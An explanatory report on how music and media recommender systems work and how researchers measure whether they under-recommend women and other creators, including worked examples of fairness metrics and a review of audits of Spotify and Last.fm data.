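# Biased recommendations in music, media and the arts: how they repeat stereotypes and leave creators out

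## How do recommendation systems decide what people see?

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a person, usually based on what people chose before. Streaming services use it to pick songs and films, online shops to pick books, and video platforms to fill a feed. Chatbots now also recommend things to read or listen to when asked. Researchers who study bias in these systems ask whether women, artists from smaller markets and minority creators get less attention than they should, and whether the software matches people with works by stereotype. Music services offer the clearest view of how recommender systems work because several have described theirs publicly.

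If a listener named Ana searches Spotify for a singer and plays an album, Spotify adds the search and the play to what it calls her taste profile, along with any skips or saves that follow. In an explanation updated in March 2026, the company names this profile as the most important input to its recommendations. Its algorithms also use Ana's language, age, device and rough location, the track's genre and release date, and other users' activity. When the album ends, a feature called Autoplay continues with songs Ana did not ask for. If she lets one play and skips the next after ten seconds, both reactions go into her profile.

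Streaming services choose the next song from a very large catalogue. Graham Davies, who heads a trade body for these services, told Canada's broadcasting regulator that it holds more than one hundred million tracks (Davies, 2025, *DIMA Remarks Before CRTC*). Large services usually narrow a catalogue like this to a few hundred candidates with a fast method, then rank them with a slower one.

### Listeners with similar histories

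The classic method is collaborative filtering, which recommends to a person what people with similar histories chose. It requires no knowledge of music. Here is an invented example showing how many times four listeners played each of five artists.

| Listener | Artist A | Artist B | Artist C | Artist D | Artist E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 40 | 25 | – | – | – |
| Ben | 30 | 20 | 12 | – | – |
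| Chloe | 35 | – | – | 22 | – |
| Dan | – | – | – | 30 | 1 |

One simple way to measure the similarity between two listeners is to divide the number of artists they share by the square root of the product of their two totals. Ana has played two artists and Ben three, and they share two, so their similarity is 2/√6, or about 0.82. Ana and Chloe have each played two artists and share one, so their similarity is 0.5. Ana and Dan share none, so theirs is zero. The software then scores each artist new to Ana by adding up her similarity to everyone who has played that artist. C scores 0.82 through Ben, D scores 0.5 through Chloe, and E scores zero, so the software recommends C.

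Dan overlaps only with Chloe, so the only new artist the system can recommend to him is A, the most popular artist in the table. This is a small example of popularity bias, the tendency to recommend already popular items more often than users' own histories would suggest. An artist with many listeners can be recommended to people who overlap with any of them, while artist E can be recommended only to people who overlap with Dan, E's only listener.

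The table does not record whether artist E is a woman or sings in Breton, but the method will still treat two groups of artists differently if one starts with fewer plays.

### From a table to vectors

With millions of listeners, most pairs share too little for a direct comparison to mean much. Matrix factorisation gets round this by compressing the table. It gives every listener a short list of numbers, a vector x, and every artist a vector y of the same length. The score for a listener and an artist is the sum of the products:

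score = x·y = x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + … + xₖyₖ

Suppose the vectors have two numbers each, with Ana at (0.9, 0.1), artist C at (0.8, 0.2) and artist D at (0.3, 0.9). Then C scores 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74 for Ana and D scores 0.27 + 0.09 = 0.36, so C ranks higher on the list. Nobody decides beforehand what the numbers stand for. One may come to track something like "acoustic" or "French rap", but many have no obvious name.

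The numbers come from training. Ferraro, Ekstrand and Bauer (2024), in *It’s Not You, It’s Me*, worked with two well-known recipes. Implicit alternating least squares, or IALS, writes a 1 wherever a listener has played an artist and a 0 everywhere else, and looks for vectors whose scores come close to those ones and zeros. In its usual form it minimises

Σ w (r − x·y)² + λ (Σ|x|² + Σ|y|²)

where r is the 1 or 0, w is a weight that grows with the number of plays, and λ sets a penalty on long vectors, which stops the model from fitting accidents. The software holds the artists' vectors still and solves for the listeners', then does the reverse, and repeats until the numbers settle. The other recipe, Bayesian personalised ranking (BPR), takes an artist the listener has played and one the listener has not, and adjusts the vectors to push the played artist's score above the other's.

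Both methods treat an empty cell as mild evidence against the artist, even though most empty cells mean only that the listener never came across the music.

### Artists with few plays

The penalty λ also explains much of the "cold start" problem, the difficulty of scoring something with little or no history. In a simplified model with one number per vector, x = 1 for every fan, and non-fans left out, the best value of y for an artist with n fans is n/(n + λ). If λ is 5, an artist with a hundred fans gets 0.95 and an artist with a single fan gets 0.17, even though their fans like them equally well. IALS also includes non-fans as zeros, which lowers the small artist's score further.

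The score is unreliable as well as low. If the vectors are longer and non-fans are still left out, a single fan determines the direction of the artist's vector, so Artist E's vector will point the same way as Dan's. If Dan played that one song by mistake, the software will recommend E to the wrong people, and the song's record will show that they skipped it.

Much music is in this position. According to Audencia's *Music streaming*, an undated page from a French business school, 93 million tracks have fewer than ten plays, while 2.6 million have passed 100,000 streams. New tracks are added daily. Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) reports that the French streaming service was receiving about 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day in June 2026, more than half of all uploads at the peak. Deezer keeps the tracks it detects out of its recommendations, and they draw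 only 1 to 3% of streams.

Cold start also affects what researchers can measure. Ferraro and colleagues began with listening records from 2013 to 2020 covering 436,789 solo artists. Following an earlier study, they kept only artists and listeners with at least fifteen recorded links, which removed more than half of the artists and left 187,471. This filter is sensible because a model can do little with artists who have so few links, but it means that results from such data describe artists who already have some audience.

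### Sound, labels and editors

Content-based methods recommend items whose traits resemble those of items a person already likes. In *Artist Gender Representation in Music Streaming*, Epps-Darling, Bouyer and Cramer mention tempo, genre, artist and historical period among the traits that services use alongside collaborative filtering. These methods can recommend a new song before anyone has played it, because it already has traits such as tempo. But they depend on the labels, and a wrong genre tag sends a song to the wrong listeners from the start.

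Human editors can also give new music a first audience, but they can't listen to all of it. Hundreds of thousands of albums and tracks reach Deezer every week, according to *Let's Get It Started* (2024), a paper on how the service presents new releases. Until early 2023, Deezer's personalised row of new albums began with releases by artists the listener already followed closely, followed by albums from the listener's favourite genres. Editors picked the albums for each genre by hand once a week, so most new releases had no chance of being shown to anyone.

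Editors at the big services choose songs with the help of data tools, and an algorithm may rank songs from a pool that editors have filled, so the line between editor and algorithm is hard to draw. Jérôme Payette, who directs an association of Quebec and francophone music publishers, described the usual categories at a hearing of the Canadian regulator, the CRTC (*Transcription, Audience du 29 septembre 2025*, 2025). Editors program some playlists outright. Other playlists, known in the trade as "algotorial", combine an editor's selection with personalized ranking. Algorithms alone compile a third group, and Payette thought the radio and autoplay functions were mostly algorithmic too.

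Payment can also affect what gets recommended. In Spotify's Discovery Mode, an artist or label can mark a song as a priority, which makes the algorithms more likely to recommend it in certain personalised sessions. In return, Spotify takes a commission on the resulting streams. The chair of the Canadian hearing put the commission at 30% of royalties and asked whether this favoured established artists. Spotify's representatives replied that small artists can use the scheme because it needs no upfront budget, and that it does not affect editorial playlists or the flagship personalised ones.

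Language models are the newest addition to these systems. For most of its history, Spotify inferred what people wanted from signals such as skips and saves. In May 2026, it told investors that listeners can now say what they want in words, and that a "Large Taste Model", trained on trillions of behavioural signals, supports its newer features (Spotify, 2026). One of these, Prompted Playlists, turns a written request into a playlist, but it still uses the person's listening history, along with current music trends (Ohio University, *Convenient personalization or death of organic discovery*, 2026).

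### What a play tells the system

Few listeners rate songs, so recommender systems mostly train on implicit feedback, which is behaviour the software uses to infer a preference, such as plays, skips and saves in music or clicks and watch time in video. The records of this behaviour are detailed. *Disrupted Routines Anticipate Musical Exploration* (2023), a study of 44,794 Deezer users, lists nine items for each listen, including how the listener reached the track, how long it played, whether the listener skipped it, and the city. Spotify counted 3.4 trillion "taste signals" a day in 2026, or roughly 4,500 for each of its 761 million active users, so the signals must be much more fine-grained than plays.

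A stream usually means a play of at least 30 seconds. Epps-Darling and colleagues adopted this definition because it reduces the effect of skipped songs, but it still counts a song playing in an empty kitchen, or a lullaby that a parent plays forty times in a week. Watch time has a similar weakness, since a long video can collect more of it than a short one that people liked better.

Streaming services know that a play is an unclear sign of taste, and some give listeners ways to adjust their recommendations. *Exclude from Your Taste Profile* (2023) describes how Spotify's engineers built a button that reduces a playlist's influence on later recommendations. They had to decide whether the button should cover every play of the playlist's songs or only plays started from the playlist, whether it should apply to past plays, and whether the software should also identify the playlist's type of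 music and discount that. More recently, Spotify has let listeners read a written summary of their taste and correct it in their own words. Deezer (2026) added controls that let listeners switch genres on or off in Flow, its endless personalised stream.

Changes in mood also make recommendation harder, because the music someone played at a party last night may not help predict what they will want on tomorrow's commute. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *The art and science of recommender systems* reports on a talk in which Mounia Lalmas, a research leader at Spotify, described one way to handle this. A 2022 model combines recent listening, which changes quickly, with a long-term profile that changes slowly.

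None of these repairs deals with the songs a person never saw. A skip at least shows that the listener heard a few seconds.

### The top of the list

People mostly choose what is at the top of a list. Researchers call this position bias, and they call the attention an item can expect from its place in the list exposure. To simulate position bias, Ferraro and colleagues had artificial listeners go down a list of ten artists, playing each with probability 0.5 and stopping after each one with probability 0.3.

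The chance of reaching position n is then 0.7 to the power n − 1. Everyone sees the top artist, 49% reach the third and 4% reach the tenth. The chance of a play at each position is half the chance of reaching it. The top three positions get about two thirds of the list's plays.

Those probabilities are assumptions, and the result depends on them. To measure exposure, the same researchers used a gentler curve, often used to evaluate search engines, in which attention falls with the logarithm of the position. On that curve, the top three of ten places get a little under half of the attention. An artist whom the software moves from second place to eighth loses attention on both curves, but the size of the loss differs a good deal between them. A small difference in score can cause such a move, and the resulting gain or loss in plays becomes part of the training data for the next version of the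 model.

### How much listening comes from recommendations

The answer depends on which plays count as recommended. Epps-Darling and colleagues divide plays into programmed streams, which come from a service's playlists or algorithms, and organic streams, which listeners seek out through search or their own libraries. These categories are hard to separate because, as *Follow the guides* (2021), an analysis of about 51 million plays by paying Deezer users, notes, a listener may first hear a song through an algorithm and then add it to a personal playlist, where later plays look organic. Algorithms also often recommend songs that the listener already knew.

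France has the best recent official figures. *La diversité musicale en streaming audio* (2025), by the country's public music agency, CNM, covers the 10,000 most-streamed tracks of 2024. On Spotify, Deezer and Amazon Music, the services' own editorial and algorithmic playlists produced 36% of those tracks' streams. Listeners' playlists produced 30%, and all other sources 35%. Besides searches, these other sources may well include some automatic play. The 10,000 tracks account for only about 38% of French streaming, so the figures apply only to hits.

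Payette told Canada's regulator that recommendations supplied 20% of the 2024 Spotify streams of 656 mostly francophone artists, and argued that about 30% would be normal. Payette based the 30% figure on public remarks by Spotify's founder and on British and French studies, and had not seen the list of artists in the sample. Loudest reported an undated count by a marketing firm, which found that algorithmic playlists alone supplied 18.7% of 25.3 billion Spotify streams going back to 2015, and just over 21% in the latest year. These figures suggest that between a fifth and slightly more than a third of music streams are programmed.

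The share is higher for discovery. Payette cited Spotify's own statement that about half of all discoveries of new artists happen through its recommendations. Unknown singers depend on these more than stars do, since few people search for a name they have never heard. Listeners also vary widely in how much they rely on recommendations. According to CNRS News, the magazine of France's national research centre, some play only what they have picked themselves, while others leave a streaming service running like a radio.

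## What counts as a biased recommendation?

Suppose a music service recommends ten singers to Ana, with eight men first and two women last. Someone who calls this list biased could mean any of three things.

People who call Ana's list of recommended songs biased may only mean that the output is unequal, which is true and can be checked by counting. Or they may mean that the software made an imbalance in Ana's listening or in the catalogue larger. If women made up a fifth of what Ana played before, counting names doesn't show any increase. A third meaning, closest to the everyday sense of discrimination, is that equally promising work gets unequal treatment. Perhaps Ana would have enjoyed the two women's songs as much as the ones above them, and the software ranked them lower anyway. Nobody can tell that from the list alone.

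One of these claims can be true when another is false. If 95% of the artists in a listener's history are men, a service that matches that share produces unequal recommendations but doesn't increase the imbalance. A service that doubles women's share can still underrate the women a listener would have liked most. Rampisela (2026) points out in *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* that no universal definition of fairness settles which claim matters. Anyone who alleges bias therefore has to say how they measured it and what they compared it with.

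### Slots and exposure

The simplest measure is a group's share of slots. Ana's list has two women in ten places, so they hold 20% of the slots wherever they stand. Rank-discounted exposure takes position into account, usually on the logarithmic curve described earlier, where the place at rank k has this weight:

weight = 1 / log₂(1 + k)

A group's share of exposure is the total weight of its places divided by the total weight of all the places on the list. The top place weighs 1, the second 0.63, the ninth 0.30 and the tenth 0.29, and all ten add up to 4.54. The two women at ranks 9 and 10 get 0.59/4.54, or about 13% of the exposure, but they would get 1.63/4.54, or about 36%, at ranks 1 and 2.

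| Position of the two women | Share of slots | Exposure, logarithmic curve | Exposure, steeper curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks 9 and 10 | 20% | 13% | 3% |
| Ranks 1 and 2 | 20% | 36% | 52% |

The last column uses the simulated listeners from the previous section, who go on to the next artist 70% of the time. Both attention curves are assumptions. *Policy Learning for Fairness in Ranking* (2019) mentions that real attention can be measured by tracking people's eyes or by swapping items between positions to see how the response changes. A streaming service can run swap experiments on its own app, but outside researchers usually can't, so they use an existing curve.

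Only one song can be first, so a single list can't give equal exposure to everyone on it. Researchers therefore often add up exposure over many lists. Exposure is still only a proxy for what artists receive. *Beyond Exposure* (2026) notes that equal exposure may not bring equal income, since the same attention can be worth more for one item than for another.

### Compared with what?

A figure of 13% or 36% means little without a baseline, and the usual baselines differ widely. Chartmetric, a music data company, has pronouns for more than 728,000 solo acts, and 18% of them use "she/her", according to Music Business Worldwide's *Chartmetric's new Make Music Equal report tracks gender representation*. WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, reports in *Music and Gender Insights* (2025) that female artists had over 30% of the world's top-streamed tracks in 2024, up from 16%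 in 2017. Women are about half of the population. If a service gave women 25% of its recommendations, that would be more than their share of available artists, less than their share of hits and about half their share of the population. The first figure counts acts and the second counts tracks, but better counting would not close gaps this wide.

**Past listening** is the natural baseline for the claim that software enlarges an imbalance. It separates what the software did from what it received, and it respects listeners' tastes. Shakespeare, Porcaro and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring Artist Gender Bias in Music Recommendation*, used a measure of this kind called bias disparity:

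bias disparity = (share of recommendations − share of past listening) / share of past listening

If women's share falls from 20% of listening to 15% of recommendations, the disparity is −0.25 for women but only about +0.06 for men, although both shares change by five percentage points. Reporting only one of these numbers can make the change look large or small.

The result can also depend on whether researchers compare each listener separately or pool them. Take a heavy listener with 900 past plays, 20% of them by women, and a light listener with 100 plays, 60% by women. The service recommends ten artists to each. Women are 10% of the heavy listener's list and 50% of the light listener's, so both get a smaller share of women than they chose for themselves. But when the two listeners are pooled, women's share rises from 24% of plays to 30% of recommendations, because the light listener accounts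 for only 10% of the plays but half of the recommendations. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, which *Simpson's Paradox in Recommender Fairness* (2022) warns can reverse an audit's conclusion.

The main objection to judging recommendations against past listening is that a service can repeat an old imbalance and still count as unbiased. Earlier recommendations also helped shape that listening, so it doesn't reflect taste alone.

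**Available artists** is a baseline that avoids this problem, and it is sensible because a service can't recommend music that nobody recorded. But it takes the catalogue as given. *Interplay between Upsampling and Regularization for Provider Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2020) explicitly assumes that the catalogue is not itself the result of exclusion, as it would be on a job site that refused to list female engineers. If women leave music because studios or labels turn them away, a service can match the catalogue perfectly and still repeat the exclusion.

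Measuring which artists are available to recommend is also hard. MusicBrainz (2024), an open, volunteer-edited music encyclopedia, listed 12.6% of its 1.8 million non-group artists as female in April 2024. But it had no gender for 44% of them, and women were 22.7% of those it listed as male or female. The share also changes with fame, and women make up 33% of Chartmetric's top 100 artists. A fairer comparison might include only artists who suit the listener or the request, since a figure for all music may be badly wrong for metal or pop.

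**The population** is the only one of these baselines that reflects barriers at every earlier stage. It also fits the worry that people who rarely see women recommended will come to think of music as men's work. *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (2021), a survey of the research, calls for attention to this kind of harm as well as to lost income. But a recommender can't create missing artists, so if women are a fifth of the artists and get half of the exposure, the average woman gets four times as much as the average man. Some people would accept this as a correction, and others would call it unfair to the men. For ethnicity or nationality, the choice of population also matters, because the listener's country and the world would give very different targets.

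Choosing among these baselines is partly a moral decision, and researchers often don't justify their choice. Ferraro and colleagues measured exposure against a target of 50% but said they were not claiming this was the right balance. *Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2022), a review of the field, found that technical papers usually take a target distribution as given and rarely discuss whether the people affected would consider it fair. Only six of the 83 technical papers it examined involved human participants. A few researchers have interviewed artists about their views.

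### Calibration

Calibration applies the past-listening baseline to each person separately. Corrêa da Silva and Jannach (2025), in *Calibrated Recommendations*, trace the term to a 2018 paper by Harald Steck, whose example was a viewer with 70 romance films and 30 action films in their history. A calibrated list for that viewer would be about 70% romance and 30% action. Researchers can do the same with artists' gender, and they often measure the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

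distance = Σ p ln(p/q)

Here p is a group's share of the person's history, q is its share of the recommendations, and the sum runs over the groups. A distance of zero means a perfect match. Women made up 20% of Ana's history and hold 20% of the slots in both versions of her list, so both versions have a distance of zero when q is measured by slots. When q is measured by exposure instead, the distance is 0.02 for the list with women at the bottom and 0.06 for the list with women at the top.

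By this measure, the list that favours women is the less calibrated of the two, because 36% is further from 20% than 13% is. But the distance does not show which group gained. An audit that reports only an average distance could mix listeners whose lists had too few women with listeners whose lists had too many.

Calibration can also use a target other than the listener's history. *Calibrated Recommendations with Contextual Bandits* (2025), which applies the same distance measure to home pages that mix music, podcasts and audiobooks, notes that some earlier work based the target on the company's own exposure goals. A page can be well calibrated to those goals and still have little to do with the listener's taste.

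Poor calibration isn't obviously unfair. *Fairness in Recommender Systems* argues that if everyone's recommendations match their histories badly, the service is simply not very good. Poor calibration becomes a question of fairness when it mainly affects people with niche tastes who are also marginalised in other ways. According to Corrêa da Silva and Jannach, good calibration has drawbacks too, because it can turn a narrow history into narrow recommendations and may preserve tastes that the person has outgrown.

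### Concentration on a few artists

A group's total share can hide large differences within the group. If women get 20% of a service's recommendations and one star gets nearly all of them, the other women gain almost nothing. The Gini index measures this sort of concentration. For n artists in order from the least recommended to the most, with x₁ to xₙ as their numbers of recommendations,

Gini = Σ (2i − n − 1) xᵢ / (n Σ xᵢ)

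The Gini index is zero when every artist gets the same number of recommendations. If four artists get 10, 10, 10 and 70 recommendations, the index is 0.45. If one of them got all 100, it would be 0.75, the maximum for four artists. With thousands of artists, the maximum is very close to 1.

Ferraro and colleagues calculated the index separately for men and women in their simulation. Women were under-recommended as a group, and their exposure was concentrated among a smaller fraction of the group than men's was. Recommending the most famous women more often could increase women's share of recommendations without reducing this concentration.

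Equal treatment of individual artists could be an aim in itself. *Post-hoc Provider Fairness Adaptation via Hierarchical Exposure Alignment* (2026) uses equal exposure for every provider as its default target. In music, that would give someone with one home recording as much exposure as Beyoncé, which few listeners would want. It would also bring women's share of exposure down to their share of the artists.

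Each of these scores is hard to interpret by itself. Rampisela gives the example of two fairness measures that both run from 0 (fairest) to 1. On the same set of recommender systems, one produced scores between 0 and 0.04 and the other between 0.6 and 1. A reader who saw only the first measure's scores would think the systems were almost perfectly fair.

### Equally promising work

Small differences in estimated quality can produce large differences in exposure. *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings* (Singh and Joachims, 2018) gives the example of a site that ranks six job applicants by the share of employers who would find each one relevant. Three men score 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78, and three women score 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75. Ranking by score puts all the men first. On the logarithmic curve, the men average 71% of the top place's exposure and the women 39%, although their average scores differ by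 only 0.03.

The women would get 50% of the total exposure if the two groups had equal shares, and 49% if exposure were proportional to relevance. The choice between equality and merit hardly matters in this example, since the ranking gives the women 36%, well short of both.

Merit is harder to measure than this suggests. Singh and Joachims mention that the women's tiny disadvantage might exist only because 3% of employers are prejudiced. In music, the plays and skips used to measure quality may also reflect listeners' prejudices. *Fairness in Ranking* (2021), a survey of the definitions, connects merit-based measures with a "what you see is what you get" view, in which the recorded scores reflect real quality. Anyone who doubts the scores has reason to doubt any finding of fairness based on them.

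A creator's total exposure can also be misleading. A service could give a folk singer as much exposure as her songs merit but recommend them only to metal fans. Her total would look fair even though those fans would probably not listen.

Pairwise accuracy avoids some of this by comparing two songs at a time. Researchers take a song that a listener liked and one that the same listener didn't, and check whether the software ranked the liked song higher. Suppose it gets this right 80% of the time when the liked song is by a man and 70% when it is by a woman. The software is then worse at recognising which songs by women a listener will like, whatever share of the list is by women. The test still needs a record of what the listener liked, so it leaves out songs that nobody has heard. Economists have tried to answer the same question about Spotify's playlists by comparing songs by men and women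 after allowing for differences such as past streaming success.

### The limits of the labels

All these comparisons by gender depend on knowing the artists' gender, which researchers often look up in MusicBrainz. The database's *Artist* page, which defines its fields, allows a gender for a person or a fictional character but not for a group. Under the site's style guide, volunteers should enter the gender an artist identifies with, but they can enter only one value, so a nonbinary trans woman is listed only as nonbinary.

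Studies of gender bias need a rule for classifying bands. Ferraro and colleagues studied only solo artists. Shakespeare and colleagues gave each band the gender of most of its members and dropped evenly split bands, so a woman who sings in a band with three men counts as part of a male act. In one of their datasets, the five most-played male acts were all bands, including Radiohead and Metallica, while the five most-played female acts were all solo singers. Limiting that dataset to solo artists would remove all five of the top male acts and none of the top female ones.

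Missing gender labels further limit the evidence. Shakespeare and colleagues could identify a gender for only 27% of the artists in their main dataset. They also excluded listeners if the gender of more than a quarter of their artists was unknown, which probably removed many fans of obscure music.

Nonbinary artists are mostly missing from the results. In the data Ferraro and colleagues used, 950 of the 436,789 artists were nonbinary (about 0.2%), too few to analyse, so the paper reports results only for men and women. MusicBrainz has added more since, and *Database statistics*, a mirror of its counts, shows 2,292 in 2026, still only 0.1% of non-group artists. Chartmetric puts the share of solo acts that use "they/them" or other pronouns at 3%. It takes pronouns from artists' biographies on streaming services, and its *Pronoun & Gender Dataset* (2024) cautions that pronouns don't always match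 gender. The company also could not say whether nonbinary artists were under-represented, because it lacked a reliable population figure for comparison.

The problem extends beyond music. In *Much Ado About Gender*, Pinney, Raj and colleagues (2023) reviewed research on search and recommendation from 2017 to 2021 and found 73 papers that used gender as a variable. Sixty-two treated it as strictly binary, and none had a category that affirmed nonbinary identities. Most relied on self-reported gender, but seven inferred it from clues such as names, voices or pictures. Such guesses can misgender people and distort the totals. If software mislabels 5% of the men and 5% of the women, a list that is really 20% female will appear to be 23% female.

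Datasets rarely record race. MusicBrainz has no field for it, although it does have one for an artist's country or region, which makes local music easier to study. The best-known exception is a series of studies that codes both gender and race, but it covers charts rather than recommendations. The latest, the USC Annenberg Inclusion Initiative's *Popular Music Still Shuts Out Women as Artists, Songwriters & Producers* (March 2026), covers 1,400 songs from the Billboard year-end charts over 14 years. An earlier edition by Smith, Pieper and colleagues, *Inclusion in the Recording Studio*, sorted people only into "white" and "not white", which is too coarse to compare Black and Asian artists. Bauer (2019), in *Allowing for equal opportunities for artists in music recommendation*, asked how the ethnic origins of little-known musicians compare with those of stars and of the whole population, but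 MusicBrainz doesn't have the data to answer this.

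## Do music services recommend women less than men?

Spotify's personalised playlist, Discover Weekly, has given women a smaller share of plays than they get when listeners choose music themselves. However, Spotify's editors seem to have ranked some new songs by women slightly higher than the songs' later success would justify. Some tests on public listening records have found a shift towards men, while others have found none. Much of the disagreement comes from how researchers treat bands, which kinds of recommendation they group together and what they compare the results with.

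### Women's share of the industry

Women were 36.1% of the artists on Billboard's year-end Hot 100 for 2025, according to the USC Annenberg Inclusion Initiative, compared with 22.7% in 2012 and 37.7% in 2024. Groups contributed a lot to the 2025 figure, especially Huntr/x, the fictional band from the film *KPop Demon Hunters*. Among individual artists, women's share fell from 38.9% in 2024 to 34.5% in 2025, slightly below its 2012 level. Women were only 14.5% of the songwriters and 4.4% of the producers. Studies of recommendations nearly always count performers, the role in which women are best represented.

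Women make up a smaller share of artists outside the hits. They are 29.7% of the creators on the rosters of more than 500 labels, publishers, managers and booking agencies, according to an index published in August 2026. Labels have also been signing fewer women relative to men: in the first half of 2026, women made up 34.3% of new signings, down from 38.4% in 2023 (ArtistDirect's *Musics Gender Parity Index Reveals Women Hold Less Than 30% of Industry* (2026)). Among solo acts, 17% of undiscovered artists and around 28% of superstars use "she/her", according to Chartmetric's *Make Music Equal Report* (2025).

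So a service that favours famous solo artists could easily recommend more women. The pattern can change when bands are included. Shakespeare and colleagues used data that classified each band by the gender of most of its members. In that data, women were 16% of the most-played fifth of artists and 18% of the rest. In 2020, Epps-Darling and colleagues had professional curators label 1,330 Spotify acts at six levels of popularity. Women, nonbinary artists and mixed groups together had a larger share among beginners than at the middle levels. The share of solo women was higher again at the top level, but there were fewer mixed groups there. The curators could find no information on at least 300 other acts, so the figures for beginners are the least certain.

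### Tests on public listening records

Outside researchers can't see what Spotify recommends to all its users, so they often train their own recommenders on published listening histories. Two well-known audits used the same two old datasets from Last.fm, a site that logs what its members play. One dataset dates from autumn 2008 and the other came out in 2016.

Shakespeare and colleagues tested four methods that each recommended five artists per listener. All four gave men a larger share of the recommendations than men had in listeners' histories. A baseline that recommended the most popular artists shifted the results furthest towards men, while matrix factorisation and a method based on similar listeners shifted them least. This shift was stronger for male listeners in the newer of the two datasets and for female listeners in the older one.

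The researchers then repeated the test with only those listeners for whom women were more than 60% of the artists they played. There were few of them, and the samples had just 100 people from one collection and 400 from the other. This time women's share went up instead of down, so the software did not always favour men. The method based on similar listeners exaggerated whichever gender was in the majority, while matrix factorisation stayed closer to what people already played. Most listeners played mostly men, and for about 80% of listeners women were less than a fifth of the artists.

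The set-up may also have produced some of the shift. The personalised methods chose from ten artists that the listener had already played but the researchers had hidden from the methods, rather than from the whole catalogue. They tried to pick the five that the listener had played most. The baseline counted every artist in the listener's history once, however often the listener had played them. If people play all-male bands such as Radiohead and Metallica more than the other artists in their histories, even a perfect prediction of their favourites would contain a higher proportion of men than the baseline.

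Ferraro, Serra and Bauer (2021) got a different answer from the same collections in *Break the Loop* (a separate paper from the 2024 one by Ferraro, Ekstrand and Bauer). They trained an alternating least squares model (IALS) and had it recommend ten artists to each of 112,291 listeners in the newer collection. Women were 25.44% of the recommended artists, almost the same as their 25.26% share of the artists in listeners' histories.

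The two audits disagree most about the effect of recommending the most popular artists. This was the worst option for women in the first audit but raised their share to 32.44% in the second. The most likely reason is that Ferraro and colleagues kept only solo artists. Without bands like Radiohead and Metallica, singers such as Lana Del Rey, Lady Gaga and Rihanna move up the popularity ranking. Neither rule for bands is wrong, but either paper read alone would give a false idea of how recommending popular artists affects women in general.

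The extra recommendations also went to very few artists. Across all listeners, the popularity baseline recommended only 336 different artists, women and men combined, compared with 15,194 for the personalised model. When the researchers recommended songs instead of artists, women got two thirds of the baseline's recommendations, but these covered only 130 of their songs, compared with 18,825 for the personalised model. The baseline's recommendations were also much less accurate.

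Even the match between 25.44% and 25.26% is less neat for individual listeners. The paper measured the mismatch between the recommendations and listeners' histories with the Hellinger distance, which in its usual form is

distance = √(½ Σ (√p − √q)²)

where p and q are a gender's shares of the history and of the recommendations. The distance is zero for a perfect match and 1 for no overlap. The personalised model scored 0.099. For a listener with 25% women in their history, that is the distance to a list with about 38% women, or to one with about 14%. Some mismatch is unavoidable in a list of ten, which can't contain two and a half women, but rounding to two or three would give a distance of only about 0.04. So some listeners probably got noticeably more women than they were used to and others noticeably fewer, and the differences cancelled out in the total.

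### The wait for the first woman

The best-known result in *Break the Loop* is that the first man appeared at position 0.61 on average and the first woman at 6.77, counting the top place as 0. These averages don't show that the software pushes women down everyone's list. A popular account of the research in The Music Network, an Australian trade publication, gives that impression by describing a list in which the first track is by a man, "along with the next six".

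Some gap would appear even if the software ignored gender, because men outnumber women. If a share p of the artists are women and the order is random, the average number of men before the first woman is

(1 − p) / p

and the average number of women before the first man is p/(1 − p). With p at 25.44%, the first woman should be at position 2.93 and the first man at 0.34. The paper's own random baseline agrees with the formula. It had 23.3% women, for whom the formula predicts 3.29 and 0.30, and the researchers measured 3.30 and 0.30.

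On average, the first woman appeared nearly four places later than she would have by chance. The first man also appeared later than by chance, at 0.61 instead of 0.34, so some lists must have opened with several women in a row. The software can't simply have moved women down in every list, because the first man would then have appeared earlier.

This happens when some listeners' lists are mostly women and others' have hardly any. In an invented example with two kinds of listener, each list is in random order, so the software never places a woman lower because of her gender.

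| Listeners | Share of all listeners | Women in their lists | First woman, average position | First man, average position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly hear women | 28% | 65% | 0.54 | 1.86 |
| Mostly hear men | 72% | 10% | 9.00 | 0.11 |
| Everyone in the example | 100% | 25.4% | 6.63 | 0.60 |
| Measured in *Break the Loop* | – | 25.4% | 6.77 | 0.61 |

The example comes very close to the real results without demoting women. It also shows why "the next six" is misleading. Just over half of these listeners find a woman in the first four places, and the average is high only because some of the others have to go very far down the list to find one. Women's share of exposure in the example would also be 25.4%, the same as their share of slots, no matter how steeply attention falls down the list.

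The real software may also have placed women lower, but the two averages can't show whether it did. To find out, researchers would need to compare women's positions in each listener's list with the positions expected by chance, given the number of women in that list. Moving women up would help if they are too low in every list, but it may do little if most listeners get almost no women.

The older collection has the same pattern, with the first woman at position 8.32 on average and the first man at 0.71. In song recommendations, women had 29% of the top 100, more than their 25.3% of past listening, but the first song by a woman came even later, at position 24.9 on average, and the first by a man at 4.7. Random order would put them at about 2.4 and 0.4. Songs by the same singer probably clustered together, so a fan of one woman might get a long run of her songs before any man appeared.

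Ferraro and colleagues also reported that the model was less accurate for songs by women, but this does not necessarily mean that the software is worse at finding women artists a listener would like. The paper split one accuracy score into a part from women's songs and a part from men's, so a gender with fewer songs in the list can score lower for that reason alone. In the results for the top ten songs, the part from women's songs was actually larger.

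### Records from inside the services

Epps-Darling and colleagues, two of whom worked at Spotify, analysed 30 days of its worldwide streams from April 2020. Women and mixed-gender groups had 23.55% of programmed streams (from Spotify's own playlists and algorithms) and 21.75% of organic streams (which listeners chose themselves). By this comparison, recommendations raised their share slightly.

The gap of 1.8 percentage points is small enough to have other causes, such as differences in genre. About 40% of pop streams in the study included a woman, while 95% of rap and hip-hop streams were by men only, and metal had almost no all-female acts. If programmed streams contained five percentage points more pop than organic ones and five points less rap, women's share would be 1.75 points higher among programmed streams, even if it was the same within each genre. The paper doesn't break down the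 comparison by genre.

The records also leave out any song that Spotify recommended and the listener skipped within 30 seconds. The streams therefore understate women's share of recommendations if listeners skip songs by unfamiliar women more often than songs by unfamiliar men, and overstate it if they skip the men's songs more often.

A bigger problem is that "programmed" combines the choices of editors with those of algorithms. *Spotify Listening Patterns by Gender*, a web page that summarised daily listening across the service, separated the two. When listeners chose their own music, 23.1% of streams were of music by women or mixed groups, compared with 23.2% on Spotify's editorial playlists and 19.7% on its algorithmic playlist, Discover Weekly. The page has no date, but The Lumberjack (2025), a student newspaper in California, quoted two of its other figures as data from 2023.

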